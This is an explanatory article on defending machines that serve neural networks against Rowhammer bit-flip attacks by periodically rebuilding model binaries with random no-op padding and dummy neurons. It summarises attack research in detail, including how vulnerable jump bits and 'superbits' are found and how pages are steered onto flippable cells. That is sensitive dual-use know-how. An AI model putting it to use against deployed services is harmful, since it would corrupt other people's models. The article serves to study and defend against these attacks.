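# Periodic re-randomisation of deployed model binaries against fault-injection attacks

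## What does the attacker attack, and what does the defence change?

Periodic re-randomisation is a software defence for machines that serve neural networks. At regular intervals, it replaces the compiled program that runs a model with one that computes the same results but places its instructions at new random positions. It defends against bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker deliberately causes a hardware error (fault injection) that changes a bit in the memory holding the model's weights or code. A single well-chosen flip in the code can reduce a classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang) proposes rebuilding a service's executables and libraries as often as every ten minutes, so that an attacker's knowledge of where the important bits are keeps going out of date.

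### From a trained model to running code

A trained model consists of a structure (the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output) and weights (the numbers set during training). A processor cannot execute either directly, so other software has to turn the operations into machine instructions, usually in one of two ways.

On the first route, a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow reads the model as a graph of operations and passes the heavy arithmetic to a library. For matrix multiplication on a CPU, this library typically implements BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a standard set of linear-algebra routines. OpenBLAS, a popular implementation, comes on Linux as a shared library, a .so file whose machine code any program can load when it runs. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) targeted OpenBLAS because many different models use the same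 library code, so an attacker who flips a bit there needs to know nothing about the model. They counted 843,724 instructions in the file, about 8% of them branches.

The second route uses a deep-learning compiler, such as the open-source TVM or Meta's Glow. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The compiler takes a model exported from a framework, converts it into an intermediate form, merges and reorders operations to suit the hardware, and emits machine code that encodes the model's structure. The output is either a standalone executable or a .so file, and it usually needs no outside mathematics library because the compiler has built every operation into it. In the executables that Chen and colleagues compiled, the code ranged from about 18 kilobytes for a simple digit recogniser to about 845 kilobytes for a 121-layer image classifier.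 The weights are stored outside the code, in a read-only data section or, with Glow, in a separate file.

Large language models mostly run on GPUs, but *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attack on CPU code can still disrupt them. The paper studied just-in-time compilation, in which PyTorch compiles parts of a model while the service is running. The GPU does the arithmetic, but ordinary code on the CPU chooses which compiled piece to run and submits the work. A single flipped bit in that CPU code was enough to turn a model's answers into gibberish.

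A vulnerable bit is a bit in the weights or code that harms the output when flipped. In code, the typical example is a bit in a conditional jump, an instruction that sends the processor down one of two paths depending on a test. On x86 processors, the encodings of "jump if the test holds" and "jump if it does not" differ in one bit. Flipping that bit reverses the decision but leaves a valid instruction, so the program tends to keep running and produce wrong results instead of crashing.

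### Pages, Rowhammer and the match

The operating system assigns physical memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. When a program loads a library, the first 4,096 bytes of the file go into one page, the next 4,096 into another, and so on. These pages can lie anywhere in physical memory and in any order, but the bytes inside each page keep the order they have in the file. An instruction at position x in the file therefore always sits at the same offset in its page, which is the remainder when x is divided by 4,096. Anyone who has an identical copy of the file can work out that offset from the copy alone.

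Most published bit-flip attacks use Rowhammer to change such a bit. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row, normally every 64 milliseconds. Accessing a row very often makes the cells in nearby rows leak faster, and some of them lose their value before the next refresh. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) dates the first comprehensive study of the effect to 2014. The attacker accesses only rows near the victim's row, and so needs no permission to write to the victim's memory. The operating system does not detect the change either. Linux keeps file contents in a shared store in memory called the page cache, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it continues to give the altered page to every program that uses the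 library.

Hammering can flip only certain cells, whose positions depend on the memory chip and not on the data they hold. Each flips in only one direction, either from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The number of flippable cells varies enormously between machines. Wang and colleagues observed 137 flips on just 49 pages of their test machine, which had 16 gigabytes of memory. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 20,088 flippable bits in 64 megabytes of another machine's memory, an average of more than one per page.

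An attack on code has three phases. The attacker first tests memory to find its flippable cells, which is called templating. The attacker then gets the operating system to place the page containing the vulnerable bit onto a physical page with a suitable cell, and finally hammers to flip the bit. The second phase works only if the cell and the vulnerable bit have the same offset within the page, down to the individual bit, and the whole defence relies on this condition. The operating system moves whole pages without shifting their contents, so a flippable cell at offset 592 of a physical page can only damage whatever lies at offset 592 of the page placed there. For the flip to be useful, the cell must also flip in the direction the attacker needs.

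How demanding is that? Abumandour and colleagues give a simple model. Suppose that each cell is flippable independently with probability p and that the attacker has templated m pages. The chance that at least one page has a flippable cell at one exact offset is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^m,

which is close to mp when mp is small. For memory with 0.01 flippable bits per million and one gigabyte templated (262,144 pages), they obtain 0.0026, so an attacker with a single target bit would almost always fail. Their own server was far weaker, with 37.4 flippable bits per million. In the same formula, that rate and the 256 megabytes they templated there give about 0.91, or about 0.71 if only cells that flip in the required direction count. Real attackers often have many vulnerable bits to choose from, which helps them further. On bad memory, then, a match is likely to exist somewhere. What the attacker needs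 is to know which offset to match.

The same researchers list ten earlier bit-flip attacks, including the attacks on code by Li and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. All ten require the attacker to flip specific bits, but the researchers' own attack, which targets weights, does not.

### Who the attacker is

Papers on these attacks mostly share a threat model. The attacker runs an ordinary, unprivileged process on the same physical machine as the victim. The operating system works correctly and keeps processes apart, so the attacker cannot read the victim's memory or alter its files. The papers differ on what the attacker knows about the software. Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows the framework and its library, while Chen and colleagues assume the attacker knows the model's structure but not its weights.

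Yan and colleagues, who propose a defence, assume that the attacker knows much more: the architecture, the weights, the training data, the compiler and its settings, and the details of the defence. Only the random numbers that the defence draws and the resulting binaries are hidden. This adaptive attacker is the right one to plan against, because a defence that relies on keeping its method secret does not stay useful for long. They exclude attackers with full system privileges, who could overwrite the victim's memory without Rowhammer.

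The threat model covers shared clouds where customers who do not trust one another run code on the same host. Slides from the security conference Black Hat list Meta, AWS and Google as companies that run compiled models in resource-sharing environments. The threat model also covers edge devices, small computers that run models close to where the data arises, when they run other parties' software too. It excludes a machine on which the operator runs only its own trusted code, because the attacker cannot run code there to trigger Rowhammer. However, a dedicated server with a single tenant is within the threat model if it executes customers' scripts or plug-ins, since researchers have triggered Rowhammer from JavaScript in a browser. Attackers who need physical access, for instance to aim radiation at a chip, are outside the threat model.

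The hardware evidence for attacks on cloud servers is limited. Wang and colleagues used a server with error-correcting memory to study which code flips do harm, but they ran their Rowhammer attacks on a desktop-class machine without error correction. Li and colleagues used a desktop processor with a single 8-gigabyte memory module. *FLIPPYRAM*, by Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, reports a fully automated test that volunteers ran on 822 systems, of which 93 (11.3%) were susceptible. That figure probably understates the problem, because in more than half of the test runs the tools failed at an earlier step, working out how addresses map onto the memory chips. It also describes volunteers' computers, not data centres. To find out whether a given fleet is vulnerable, an operator has to test that fleet's memory.

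### Why address randomisation does not help

Operating systems already randomise where programs lie in memory, using address space layout randomisation (ASLR). It gives a program's executable, libraries, stack and heap new starting addresses each time the program runs. According to Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*, most modern Linux distributions switch it on by default. ASLR works well against an attacker who must supply a particular function's address to hijack a program. It does not protect against a bit flip in code. The reason is evident from the original design document by PaX, a project that hardened the Linux kernel.

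According to the document, the lowest address bit randomised for libraries and the main executable on 32-bit x86 machines is bit 12. Changing that bit moves an address by 4,096 bytes, or one page. The twelve bits below it, which encode the offset within the page, never change. ASLR therefore moves the whole file by a whole number of pages and leaves the contents of each page unchanged. (PaX randomised the stack from bit 4 upwards, so data there does shift within pages.) Moreover, ASLR changes virtual addresses, which programs use and the hardware translates into physical locations. Two programs may have OpenBLAS at different virtual addresses while both execute the same physical copy from the page cache, and Rowhammer acts on the physical copy.

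ASLR protects weights slightly more than it protects code. A program often loads weights into its heap, the memory it requests while running, and Abumandour and colleagues found that ASLR changed which heap pages held their target weights from one load to the next. Their attack still succeeded because the pages stayed within a limited range of positions that the researchers could prepare for.

### Moving the target inside the page

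To protect code, a defence has to keep changing offsets within pages. This makes it a moving-target defence, which repeatedly changes what an attacker must know to succeed. The idea became a US research theme in 2009, when NITRD, the federal programme for networking and information technology research, made it one of five subjects of a national summit under the motto "attacks only work once if at all". Zhuang (2015) described the aim as invalidating what the attacker has learned, and noted that the field still had no standard definition.

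The PaX developers judged it infeasible to re-randomise a program while it runs, because part of the information needed to relocate the code is lost by then. Re-randomisation of model binaries avoids this problem by building a new file and starting a new process from it. Yan and colleagues insert no-op instructions at random places in the code, which shifts everything after them.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a vulnerable jump in a mathematics library lies at byte 614,992 of the file. Since 150 × 4,096 = 614,400, the jump is at offset 592 of page 150 (counting from zero). The attacker wants to change the lowest bit of that byte from 1 to 0, and has used templating to find a physical page where the same bit at the same offset can be flipped in that direction. Once page 150 occupies that physical page, the attacker can reverse the jump.

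The operator then rebuilds the library. Padding in earlier functions shifts the code forward by 48 bytes, and five no-op bytes just before the jump bring its total shift to 53 bytes.

| State of the service | Position in file | Page | Offset | Does the cell match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 614,992 | 150 | 592 | Yes |
| Same file, restarted under ASLR | 614,992 | 150 | 592 | Yes |
| New file, code moved by 53 bytes | 615,045 | 150 | 645 | No |
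| New file, code moved by 4,096 bytes | 619,088 | 151 | 592 | Yes |

An attacker who still relies on the old layout steers page 150 onto the same physical page and hammers as before. The cell at offset 592 now holds a bit of some other instruction, or of the padding. Hammering has no effect if that bit is already 0. If it is 1, it flips, and this unintended change usually does little to the model's output but can crash the program. The last row of the table shows that a shift by a whole number of pages, the only kind ASLR produces, is not enough, because the attacker can restore the match by steering the neighbouring page instead.

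The rebuild leaves the flippable memory cells where they were, so the attacker's record of them is still accurate. An attacker who learned that the jump now sits at offset 645 could search that record for a flippable cell at that offset, and would probably find one on memory as weak as that in Abumandour and colleagues' server. A single re-randomisation therefore protects the service only while the new offset stays unknown, so the operator has to keep repeating it.

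## How much damage can a flipped bit in model code do?

Re-randomisation makes sense only if a well-aimed flip does great harm and a flip that misses does little. Researchers have shown convincingly that well-aimed flips do great harm in shared libraries and compiled executables. There is less evidence that misses do little harm, and how much they do varies a lot with the kind of binary.

### One reversed jump in a shared library

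Attacks on libraries began with FrameFlip, Li and colleagues' attack on OpenBLAS. They targeted the library's matrix-multiplication routine, which contains 116 branches. For each branch, they recompiled the library with only that branch reversed, ran ten trained image classifiers on it, and recorded the accuracy. They then used Rowhammer to reverse a branch in memory on a test machine. The table shows the effect of a single flip.

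| Image set | Classes | Classifiers tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 3 | 71.6–76.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 3 | 92.4–95.1% | 0.7–1.2% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 3 | 92.5–93.6% | 9.5–10.0% | 10% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 1 | 88.9% | 6.5% | 10% |

Several of these results are worse than guessing. Li and colleagues explain that a reversed jump sends the same input down the same wrong path every time instead of adding random noise, so a model that was usually right becomes consistently wrong.

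One flip in code can be enough because a matrix-multiplication routine runs repeatedly as an input passes through the network, so one wrong branch in it corrupts the result of layer after layer. A weight is only one number among millions, and a network tolerates most small errors in its weights. The two weight attacks that Li and colleagues used for comparison needed 11 and 23 simultaneous flips on ImageNet. Needing only one flip makes an attack more practical because flippable memory cells are usually sparse, and an attacker will rarely find a physical page with several of them in the right places.

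The results also confirm that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model, since at least nine of the 116 branches were among the most damaging for all ten classifiers. An attacker can therefore choose a bit by experimenting with a public copy of the library and any convenient model, and expect flipping it to damage a model they have never seen. Retraining the victim's model does not prevent this, because it changes the weights but not the library.

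The flip also affects anything else that uses the library, including some defences. Li and colleagues tested DeepDyve, which runs a small "checker" model alongside the main one and recomputes the answer when the two disagree. The flip corrupted both models, and DeepDyve's false-positive rate rose to 99.42%. DeepDyve could no longer correct errors, although an operator would have noticed the alarms.

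According to Li and colleagues, the fault lasts until the system reboots, because the damaged copy of the library stays in the page cache. Restarting only the model service may not help, because the new process can receive the same cached page. The fault may end before a reboot, though. Li and colleagues note that the system can drop pages from the cache at any time, and the next access would then load a clean copy from disk.

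The researchers demonstrated FrameFlip only on image classifiers running on CPUs under Linux, and they assumed that the victim loads OpenBLAS as a separate shared file. If a developer instead copies the library's functions into the program itself (static linking), the attacker no longer knows where the functions are, but the vulnerable bits are still there. Yan and colleagues found 61 and 77 harmful jumps when they statically linked OpenBLAS into programs running two different classifiers.

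### Thousands of vulnerable bits in a compiled model

A compiled executable has no shared mathematics library to attack, but its own code is at least as fragile as such a library. Chen and colleagues built 16 executables from five model structures (four image classifiers and one image generator) with the compilers TVM and Glow, then searched the code for single bits whose flip ruins the model without crashing it. They counted a classifier as ruined if its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, and the generator as ruined if most of its outputs changed content or its image quality shifted drastically.

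They report an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per executable. The smallest model, a digit recogniser, had 1,733, and one version of a 121-layer classifier had 35,109. The vulnerable bits were spread fairly evenly through the code, and no single operation accounted for most of them. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision and makes attacks on weights harder, gave little protection. Quantised models had a lower proportion of vulnerable bits, but their code was longer, and each still had more than 11,000 such bits.

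Reversed jumps explain only some of this. Chen and colleagues analysed 30 randomly chosen vulnerable bits by hand, excluding those that several models shared. Flipping 14 of them disrupted the program's decisions. Another 13 disrupted the flow of data, for instance by making every parallel thread write its results to the same place. Two caused the program to store numbers a few bytes away from where it later read them, so it read absurdly large values. The last flip shortened a no-op that the compiler had inserted as padding, which made the processor misread the instructions after it. Flips in padding can therefore do damage, which matters for a defence that works by adding more of it.

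A flipped bit can also push a model towards particular outputs. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, scanned 13 TVM executables and found that about 80% of the vulnerable bits made the model give one particular label to most inputs. In the earlier study, one flip made a generator of handwritten digits produce almost only ones and nines. An attacker with thousands of bits to choose from may therefore have some control over which wrong answer the model gives.

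Without the victim's weights, an attacker cannot test bits on the victim's own executable, so Chen and colleagues used substitutes:

1. The attacker builds several models with the victim's structure and trains each on a different fake dataset, made of random noise with arbitrary labels.
2. The attacker compiles them with the same compiler. Because the weights are stored outside the code, all the executables have the same code layout as the victim's.
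3. The attacker flips bits in these copies and keeps only those that ruin every one of them.

The researchers call the surviving bits "superbits". The method works because many bits are vulnerable more because of the structure of the computation than because of the particular weights. Among the unquantised TVM classifiers, roughly half of the vulnerable bits in one executable were also vulnerable in two others whose models were trained on different data. Training the substitutes matters, even on noise, because trained weights respond strongly to some parts of an input and ignore others, while untrained weights respond about equally to all parts. With ten fake datasets, about 70% of the selected bits were vulnerable in the victim, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random.

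The researchers then attacked nine of the executables with Rowhammer, five times each. If a flip did not have the desired effect, they tried another superbit. The first flip was enough in 71.1% of the attacks (32 of 45), and 95.6% (43 of 45) succeeded within three flips. No victim crashed, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The results leave little doubt that an attacker who knows the layout can target damaging bits accurately, although the sample is small and comes from one machine with one 8-gigabyte memory module, so the percentages would differ on other hardware.

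### How often does a misplaced flip do harm?

Re-randomisation is based on the assumption that a bit flip in the wrong place usually has no important effect. For weights, Yan and colleagues rely on earlier work that found random flips have a negligible effect, although the attack by Abumandour and colleagues shows that some attacks on weights do not need to flip a specific bit. For code, Yan and colleagues ran their own test.

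Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a compiled copy of OpenBLAS, one at a time, and ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs after each change. Only 85 reversals lowered the accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. The remaining 99.8% had no visible effect. They conclude that code, like weights, is naturally resilient to random flips, and estimate that less than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable.

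The result is sound, but it covers only one library, one model and one kind of instruction. The choice of model seems to matter least. In the same test program, Yan and colleagues found between 61 and 85 harmful jumps for three classifiers at three compiler settings. When they ran the classifiers through PyTorch instead, the number fell to between 28 and 34.

The choice of library matters much more. OpenBLAS is a general-purpose library, and an image classifier uses only a few of its routines. Yan and colleagues note that the functions prone to attack come from eight source files. Reversing a jump that never runs cannot do harm, so the 99.8% figure partly reflects how much of the library the model doesn't use. Li and colleagues' results for the matrix-multiplication routine support this reading. Depending on the classifier, at least 12 to 23 of the routine's 116 branches destroyed more than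 70% of the model's accuracy when reversed. That is 10% to 20% of the branches, compared with 0.055% of the jumps in the whole library.

This contrast matters because a misplaced flip lands near its intended target rather than at a random point in the library. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the inserted no-ops lengthened a file of roughly 13 megabytes by only 4 to 47 kilobytes. A flip aimed at a jump's old position therefore lands within a few dozen kilobytes of the jump, possibly in the same heavily used routine.

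Yan and colleagues tested near misses by having an attacker flip the bits around each old address, up to 77 positions away. They saw more crashes and timeouts but no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but the attacker flipped every bit in the range. If all those flips happen together, the program will probably crash before anyone can measure its accuracy, so the test reveals less than it might about a single near miss.

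The most serious limitation is the restriction to jumps. Reversing each jump tests one bit per jump, about 0.14% of the bits in a file of that size. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how sensitive other instructions are, so they also insert no-ops in places their search did not flag. The scans of compiled executables did try other instructions, and their results look very different.

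### An estimate for compiled executables

If an executable has V vulnerable bits among N bits of code, a flip at a uniformly random position hits one of them with probability

q = V / N.

The table applies this to some of the TVM executables that Chen and colleagues scanned. The ImageNet row comes from the *BITSHIELD* scan, and the others come from the study of 16 executables.

| Executable | Bits of code (N) | Vulnerable bits (V) | q | About one in |
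|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digit recogniser) | 68,800 | 1,733 | 2.5% | 40 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 311,808 | 8,091 | 2.6% | 39 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 459,808 | 22,008 | 4.8% | 21 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 1,317,424 | 35,109 | 2.7% | 38 |
| DenseNet-121, quantised | 2,666,280 | 13,944 | 0.5% | 191 |
| DCGAN (image generator) | 220,560 | 16,634 | 7.5% | 13 |

The weighted average over all 16 executables in the original study is 2.0%, which matches the 2% success rate of randomly chosen bits. Even the lowest share in the table is about fifty times the upper limit of 0.01% given by Yan and colleagues. The ImageNet row is closest to their experiment because it uses the same type of model and the same images. Their search of a TVM executable for this combination found 72 vulnerable bits, all in jumps, while the full scan found 22,008. The compiler versions differ, but that can hardly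 explain a factor of 300. The full scan also used a stricter definition, counting only bits that reduce the model to guessing, whereas Yan and colleagues counted any bit that lowered accuracy.

Two corrections bring the estimate down. First, the total code section sizes that Chen and colleagues list for each model are roughly 1.5 to 2.6 times what the bit counts in their results imply. If the scans left out supporting code that contains no vulnerable bits, the average falls from 2.0% to a little under 1%. Second, each flippable cell flips in only one direction. For the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-50, about 64% of the vulnerable bits are zeros that must become ones, so the chance of harm per hammering attempt is about 1.7% with a cell that turns zeros into ones and 0.9% with a cell that turns ones into zeros.

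There is also some direct evidence for a lower figure. Yan and colleagues applied their defence to three TVM executables and flipped the bits at the 278 positions where the vulnerable jumps had been. Average accuracy was exactly the same as without an attack. At a rate of 2%, one would expect five or six harmful hits among 278 flips, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. At a rate just under 1%, the expected number would be two or three, and seeing none would be only mildly surprising. These calculations treat the flips as independent and evenly spread, which is only roughly true. The tests are too few to support a firm estimate, but a rate of around 1% fits both sets of results better than 2% or 0.01%.

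For a compiled model, re-randomisation probably cuts the success rate of a single flip from about 70% to about 1%, or perhaps 5% for the more fragile executables. For a large shared library, the rate may be even lower if the flip lands outside the few routines that the model uses. Crashes and timeouts are additional failures for a service that has to stay available. Yan and colleagues do not count a bit as vulnerable if flipping it only crashes the program, but in their OpenBLAS test, crashes and timeouts outnumbered losses of accuracy by 148 to 85.

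A low rate of harm per flip also does not protect a service from an attacker who can keep trying. If each misplaced flip does harm with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n flips does harm is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1%, ten flips give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and 69 flips give an even chance. With q at 4.8%, as in the ImageNet executable, 15 flips give an even chance.

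## How is a new binary with the same behaviour made?

To make a new binary with ObfusBFA, Yan and colleagues search the program for vulnerable bits, choose a random pattern of dummy operations that moves those bits, compare the new positions with the old ones, and build and load the binary. They apply the same scheme to weights. They first described the method in June 2025, and the programme of HOST (2026), an IEEE hardware security symposium, lists the paper for 7 May 2026.

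### Searching for vulnerable bits

In code, the search covers only conditional jumps. As in the OpenBLAS test described earlier, a tool reverses one jump at a time and makes a complete measurement of a model's accuracy on test images after each change. If the accuracy drops, the tool adds the jump's position to a list.

For weights, one calculation replaces all these trials. The tool computes how strongly a small change in each weight would change the model's error on test data (the gradient) and lists the weights with the largest gradients. If the model is quantised, the tool temporarily converts each layer back to floating-point numbers. The operator needs some test data but does not have to retrain the model.

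The list of vulnerable bits for compiled models is incomplete. Yan and colleagues found between 72 and 112 per TVM executable, whereas Chen and colleagues, who also tried other instructions, found an average of 16,599. The missing bits affect what the later steps can guarantee.

### Drawing and checking a pattern

Once it has the list, ObfusBFA goes through the instructions again and inserts a random number of dummy operations before each listed jump. It does the same before each of the other instructions with a preset probability, which the operator keeps low to avoid slowing the program down. It then checks the new positions of the listed jumps. If any of them matches a position on the old list, ObfusBFA discards the pattern of insertions and draws another.

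Without this check, an attacker who aims at an old address might hit a different vulnerable jump that has moved there. Yan and colleagues describe positions as counted from the start of the file, so a jump that moves by exactly 4,096 bytes would pass the check even though its offset within the page stays the same. Comparing offsets within pages would catch such jumps with little extra work. For the 85 harmful jumps they found in OpenBLAS, about 85² / 4,096 ≈ 1.8 new offsets would coincide with old ones in a random layout, so roughly one layout in six would pass this stricter check. An operator who rebuilds periodically should also compare each layout with the previous one, because an attacker may have learned the previous one.

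The check is feasible only because the list is short. If V of N positions are vulnerable and a new layout scatters them at random, about V² / N of them land on old vulnerable positions. For the TVM executable of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 72 jumps in about 57,000 bytes of code give an expected 0.1 overlaps, so most new layouts pass. If the list instead held all 22,008 vulnerable bits that the fuller scan found among 459,808, the expected number would be about 1,050, and practically no layout would pass.

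The check therefore gives no guarantee for unlisted bits. They still move, but the operator has to accept the roughly 1% to 5% chance, estimated earlier for compiled models, that a misplaced flip does harm.

### Inserting no-ops and loading the result

On x86 processors, the dummy operation is a one-byte no-op that only moves the processor on to the next instruction. These bytes cannot simply be inserted into a finished binary, because many instructions contain the distance to another place in the program, such as the destination of a jump, and the insertions would make these distances wrong. A compiler has to recalculate them.

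Yan and colleagues use LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. LLVM translates source code into an intermediate form that does not depend on the programming language, optimises it, converts it into instructions for a particular processor and writes these to object files. A linker then joins the object files into a program or library. The researchers insert the no-ops after the last optimisation, just before LLVM writes out the machine code. The optimiser might move or delete no-ops inserted earlier, which would make their final positions in the binary hard to predict. Their addition to LLVM reads the random pattern from a file that lists each location and the number of no-ops to put there. For compiled models, they use TVM to output LLVM's intermediate form, which they then process in the same way. They expect the method to transfer easily to other processors, since most have a no-op instruction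 and LLVM supports many processors.

The operator can load a new library without changing the program that uses it. When a program starts on Linux, the dynamic linker connects its function calls to the libraries that contain those functions. It searches the libraries named in the LD_PRELOAD setting first, so the operator enters the padded library there and the program's calls go to the new code. Because this happens at startup, a running process keeps its old library until the operator restarts it. A statically linked program or a standalone compiled model has no separate library to exchange, so the operator replaces the whole file.

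### Moving the weights

ObfusBFA moves the weights by adding dummy neurons and layers to the network, in a new random arrangement each time it loads the model. No-ops cannot do this because weights are data, not instructions.

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights that has one row per neuron. ObfusBFA adds a dummy neuron as an extra row of zeros and gives the next layer an extra column of zeros to receive its output. The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out other steps. Suppose a layer has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the next layer has the single row (5, 6), and the input is (1, 1). The two neurons output 3 and 7, and the next layer outputs 5 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 57. With a dummy neuron in the middle, the first layer becomes (1, 2), (0, 0), (3, 4) and the second becomes (5, 0, 6). The neurons now output 3, 0 and 7, and the result is still 57. But the first layer's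 sequence in memory has changed from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 1, 2, 0, 0, 3, 4, so the weight 3 has moved from third place to fifth.

A dummy layer multiplies its input by the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), which leaves the input unchanged. ObfusBFA places it after a layer's activation function, the non-linear step that follows the multiplication. The formula in the first version of the paper applies the activation function again after the dummy layer. This second application has no effect with the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but it would change the result with a function such as the sigmoid, so an implementation has to leave it out.

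In large language models, Yan and colleagues add dummy neurons only to the feed-forward parts. They leave the attention parts unchanged to avoid disturbing the cache of earlier results that makes text generation efficient. They tested three models with 1.8 to 7 billion parameters against BitHydra, an attack by some of the same researchers that is meant to raise the cost of running a model. The attack succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases without the defence and in none with it.

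The defence protected image classifiers well but not completely. Thirty bit flips reduced ResNet-20's accuracy on small photographs from 85.4% to 11.5% without the defence, and to 82.5% with it. When the attacker also flipped neighbouring bits, the accuracy of two models fell by about nine percentage points. One targeted attack still produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in about 23% of cases on ResNet-34, down from almost 100%. The defence also lengthened computation by 5% to 7% in tests with more than 100 flipped bits. All these tests used attacks that need to flip particular bits, unlike the attack by Abumandour and colleagues.

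### What the build times include

Yan and colleagues rebuild OpenBLAS quickly by recompiling only the eight source files that contain functions prone to attack. They also translate these files into LLVM's intermediate form in advance, so each build repeats only the final stage.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Drawing a valid pattern | 0.201 s on average, 0.442 s at most |
| Compiling the eight files | 0.683 s |
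| Linking the library | 0.103 s |
| Total | 0.99 s on average, 1.23 s at most |

The time for drawing a pattern stayed about the same for up to 1,000 protected bits.

These figures cannot include a full search. The overhead measurements imply that ResNet-50 took about 1.08 seconds per image in the C++ test program. At that speed, reversing each of the library's 154,554 jumps and classifying one image each time would take about 46 hours if the tests ran one after another, and a useful accuracy measurement needs many images. Yet Yan and colleagues write that they search again after drawing each pattern, and that the whole pipeline "typically completes within a few seconds". Both statements can be true only if the repeated search only recalculates the positions of jumps already on the list.

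That shortcut is sound because no-ops do not change what a jump does. An operator can run the full search once and reuse the list until the library, the compiler settings or the model changes. The operator should also be able to shorten the search a great deal by first recording which jumps the model executes and testing only those.

A rebuild takes about a second, but only after an initial search that may take days or weeks of computing time. The figures exclude the time needed to start a new process and load the model into it. They also cover only OpenBLAS, as Yan and colleagues give no build times for TVM executables.

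### Accuracy under attack

To test the protection for code, Yan and colleagues flipped the bits at the old positions of the listed jumps, first in the original binary and then in a padded one. The table shows some of their results, with each accuracy under attack averaged over all the listed bits. FBGEMM is another mathematics library, and the OpenBLAS rows come from builds at the compiler's optimisation level -O2.

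| Software | Classifier | Listed bits | No attack | Attack, original | Attack, padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ with OpenBLAS | ResNet-20 | 85 | 97.00% | 36.50% | 97.00% |
| C++ with OpenBLAS | VGG-16 | 64 | 95.31% | 22.50% | 95.31% |
| C++ with OpenBLAS | ResNet-50 | 85 | 91.67% | 31.20% | 91.67% |
| PyTorch with OpenBLAS | ResNet-50 | 29 | 87.50% | 6.25% | 87.50% |
| FBGEMM | ResNet-20 | 81 | 96.33% | 21.34% | 96.33% |
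| TVM executable | VGG-16 | 112 | 98.50% | 16.83% | 98.50% |
| TVM executable | ResNet-50 | 72 | 85.00% | 21.25% | 85.00% |

Padding restored the original accuracy in every configuration. The padding instructions do nothing, so, as expected, they also left accuracy unchanged when there was no attack.

The accuracy measurements are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Yan and colleagues used only part of each test set because running models on a CPU is slow. ResNet-50's normal accuracy on ImageNet is 91.67%, 87.50% or 85.00% in the table, and 75.84% in their tests of weights. These large differences, and values equal to simple fractions such as 11/12 and 7/8, suggest that some of the subsets were small. A flip that lowered accuracy by a percentage point or two could then have gone unnoticed, both in the search and in the test of the defence. In the OpenBLAS attack, the researchers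 reversed the jumps in software, so their results show what a flip does but not how often Rowhammer would produce it.

The test with neighbouring bits described earlier simulated an adaptive attacker who knows about the padding. It caused more crashes and timeouts but no loss of accuracy. Compilers usually start functions at multiples of 16 bytes, so the attacker centred the flips on the old address and on points 16 and 32 positions beyond it. The widest range ran from 45 positions before the old address to 77 after it.

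That range is too narrow to test the defence thoroughly. For ResNet-50 at -O2, the no-ops lengthened the library by 23 kilobytes, so code near the end of the file moved by about that distance. An attacker who knows the method would aim at the most likely new position rather than near the old one.

Such an attacker could guess a jump's offset within its page better than by chance, because the jump's shift is the sum of all the padding before it, and random contributions to a sum tend to even out. If n no-ops are inserted singly and independently before the jump, the standard deviation of the shift is about √n bytes. ResNet-50 had 33,494 no-ops of padding, so the standard deviation would be at most 183 bytes, much less than a 4,096-byte page. At 183 bytes, the most likely offset would have a probability of about 0.2%, compared with 0.02% if all offsets were equally likely. If the no-ops came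 in groups of 1 to 20, the standard deviation would be about 680 bytes and the most likely offset would have a probability of about 0.06%. These calculations ignore alignment, and Yan and colleagues do not specify the size of the groups.

The weakness is not serious, because even 0.2% is a small chance for a single attempt. The builder can easily remove it by adding one block of padding at the start of the code, with a length drawn uniformly from 0 to 4,095 bytes. Every offset then becomes equally likely, apart from the effects of alignment. The scattered no-ops remain useful because they change the distances between jumps. With only the padding block, an attacker who learned the position of one instruction could calculate all the others.

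### Running costs and software diversity

The padded code runs at about the same speed as the original. With OpenBLAS, processing an image took between 13.2% less and 5.0% more time across nine combinations of model and compiler setting. For the TVM executables, Yan and colleagues report between 0.6% less and 4.5% more. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so some of the variation is probably noise. The placement of the no-ops probably matters more than their number, since the largest slowdown came with 5,272 of them and the largest speed-up with 55,667. A no-op in a loop that runs millions of times adds far more time than one in code that rarely runs, and a small shift can make instructions fit the processor's cache better or worse. The library files grew by at most 0.37%, and the much smaller TVM executables grew by 0.7% to 10.7%.

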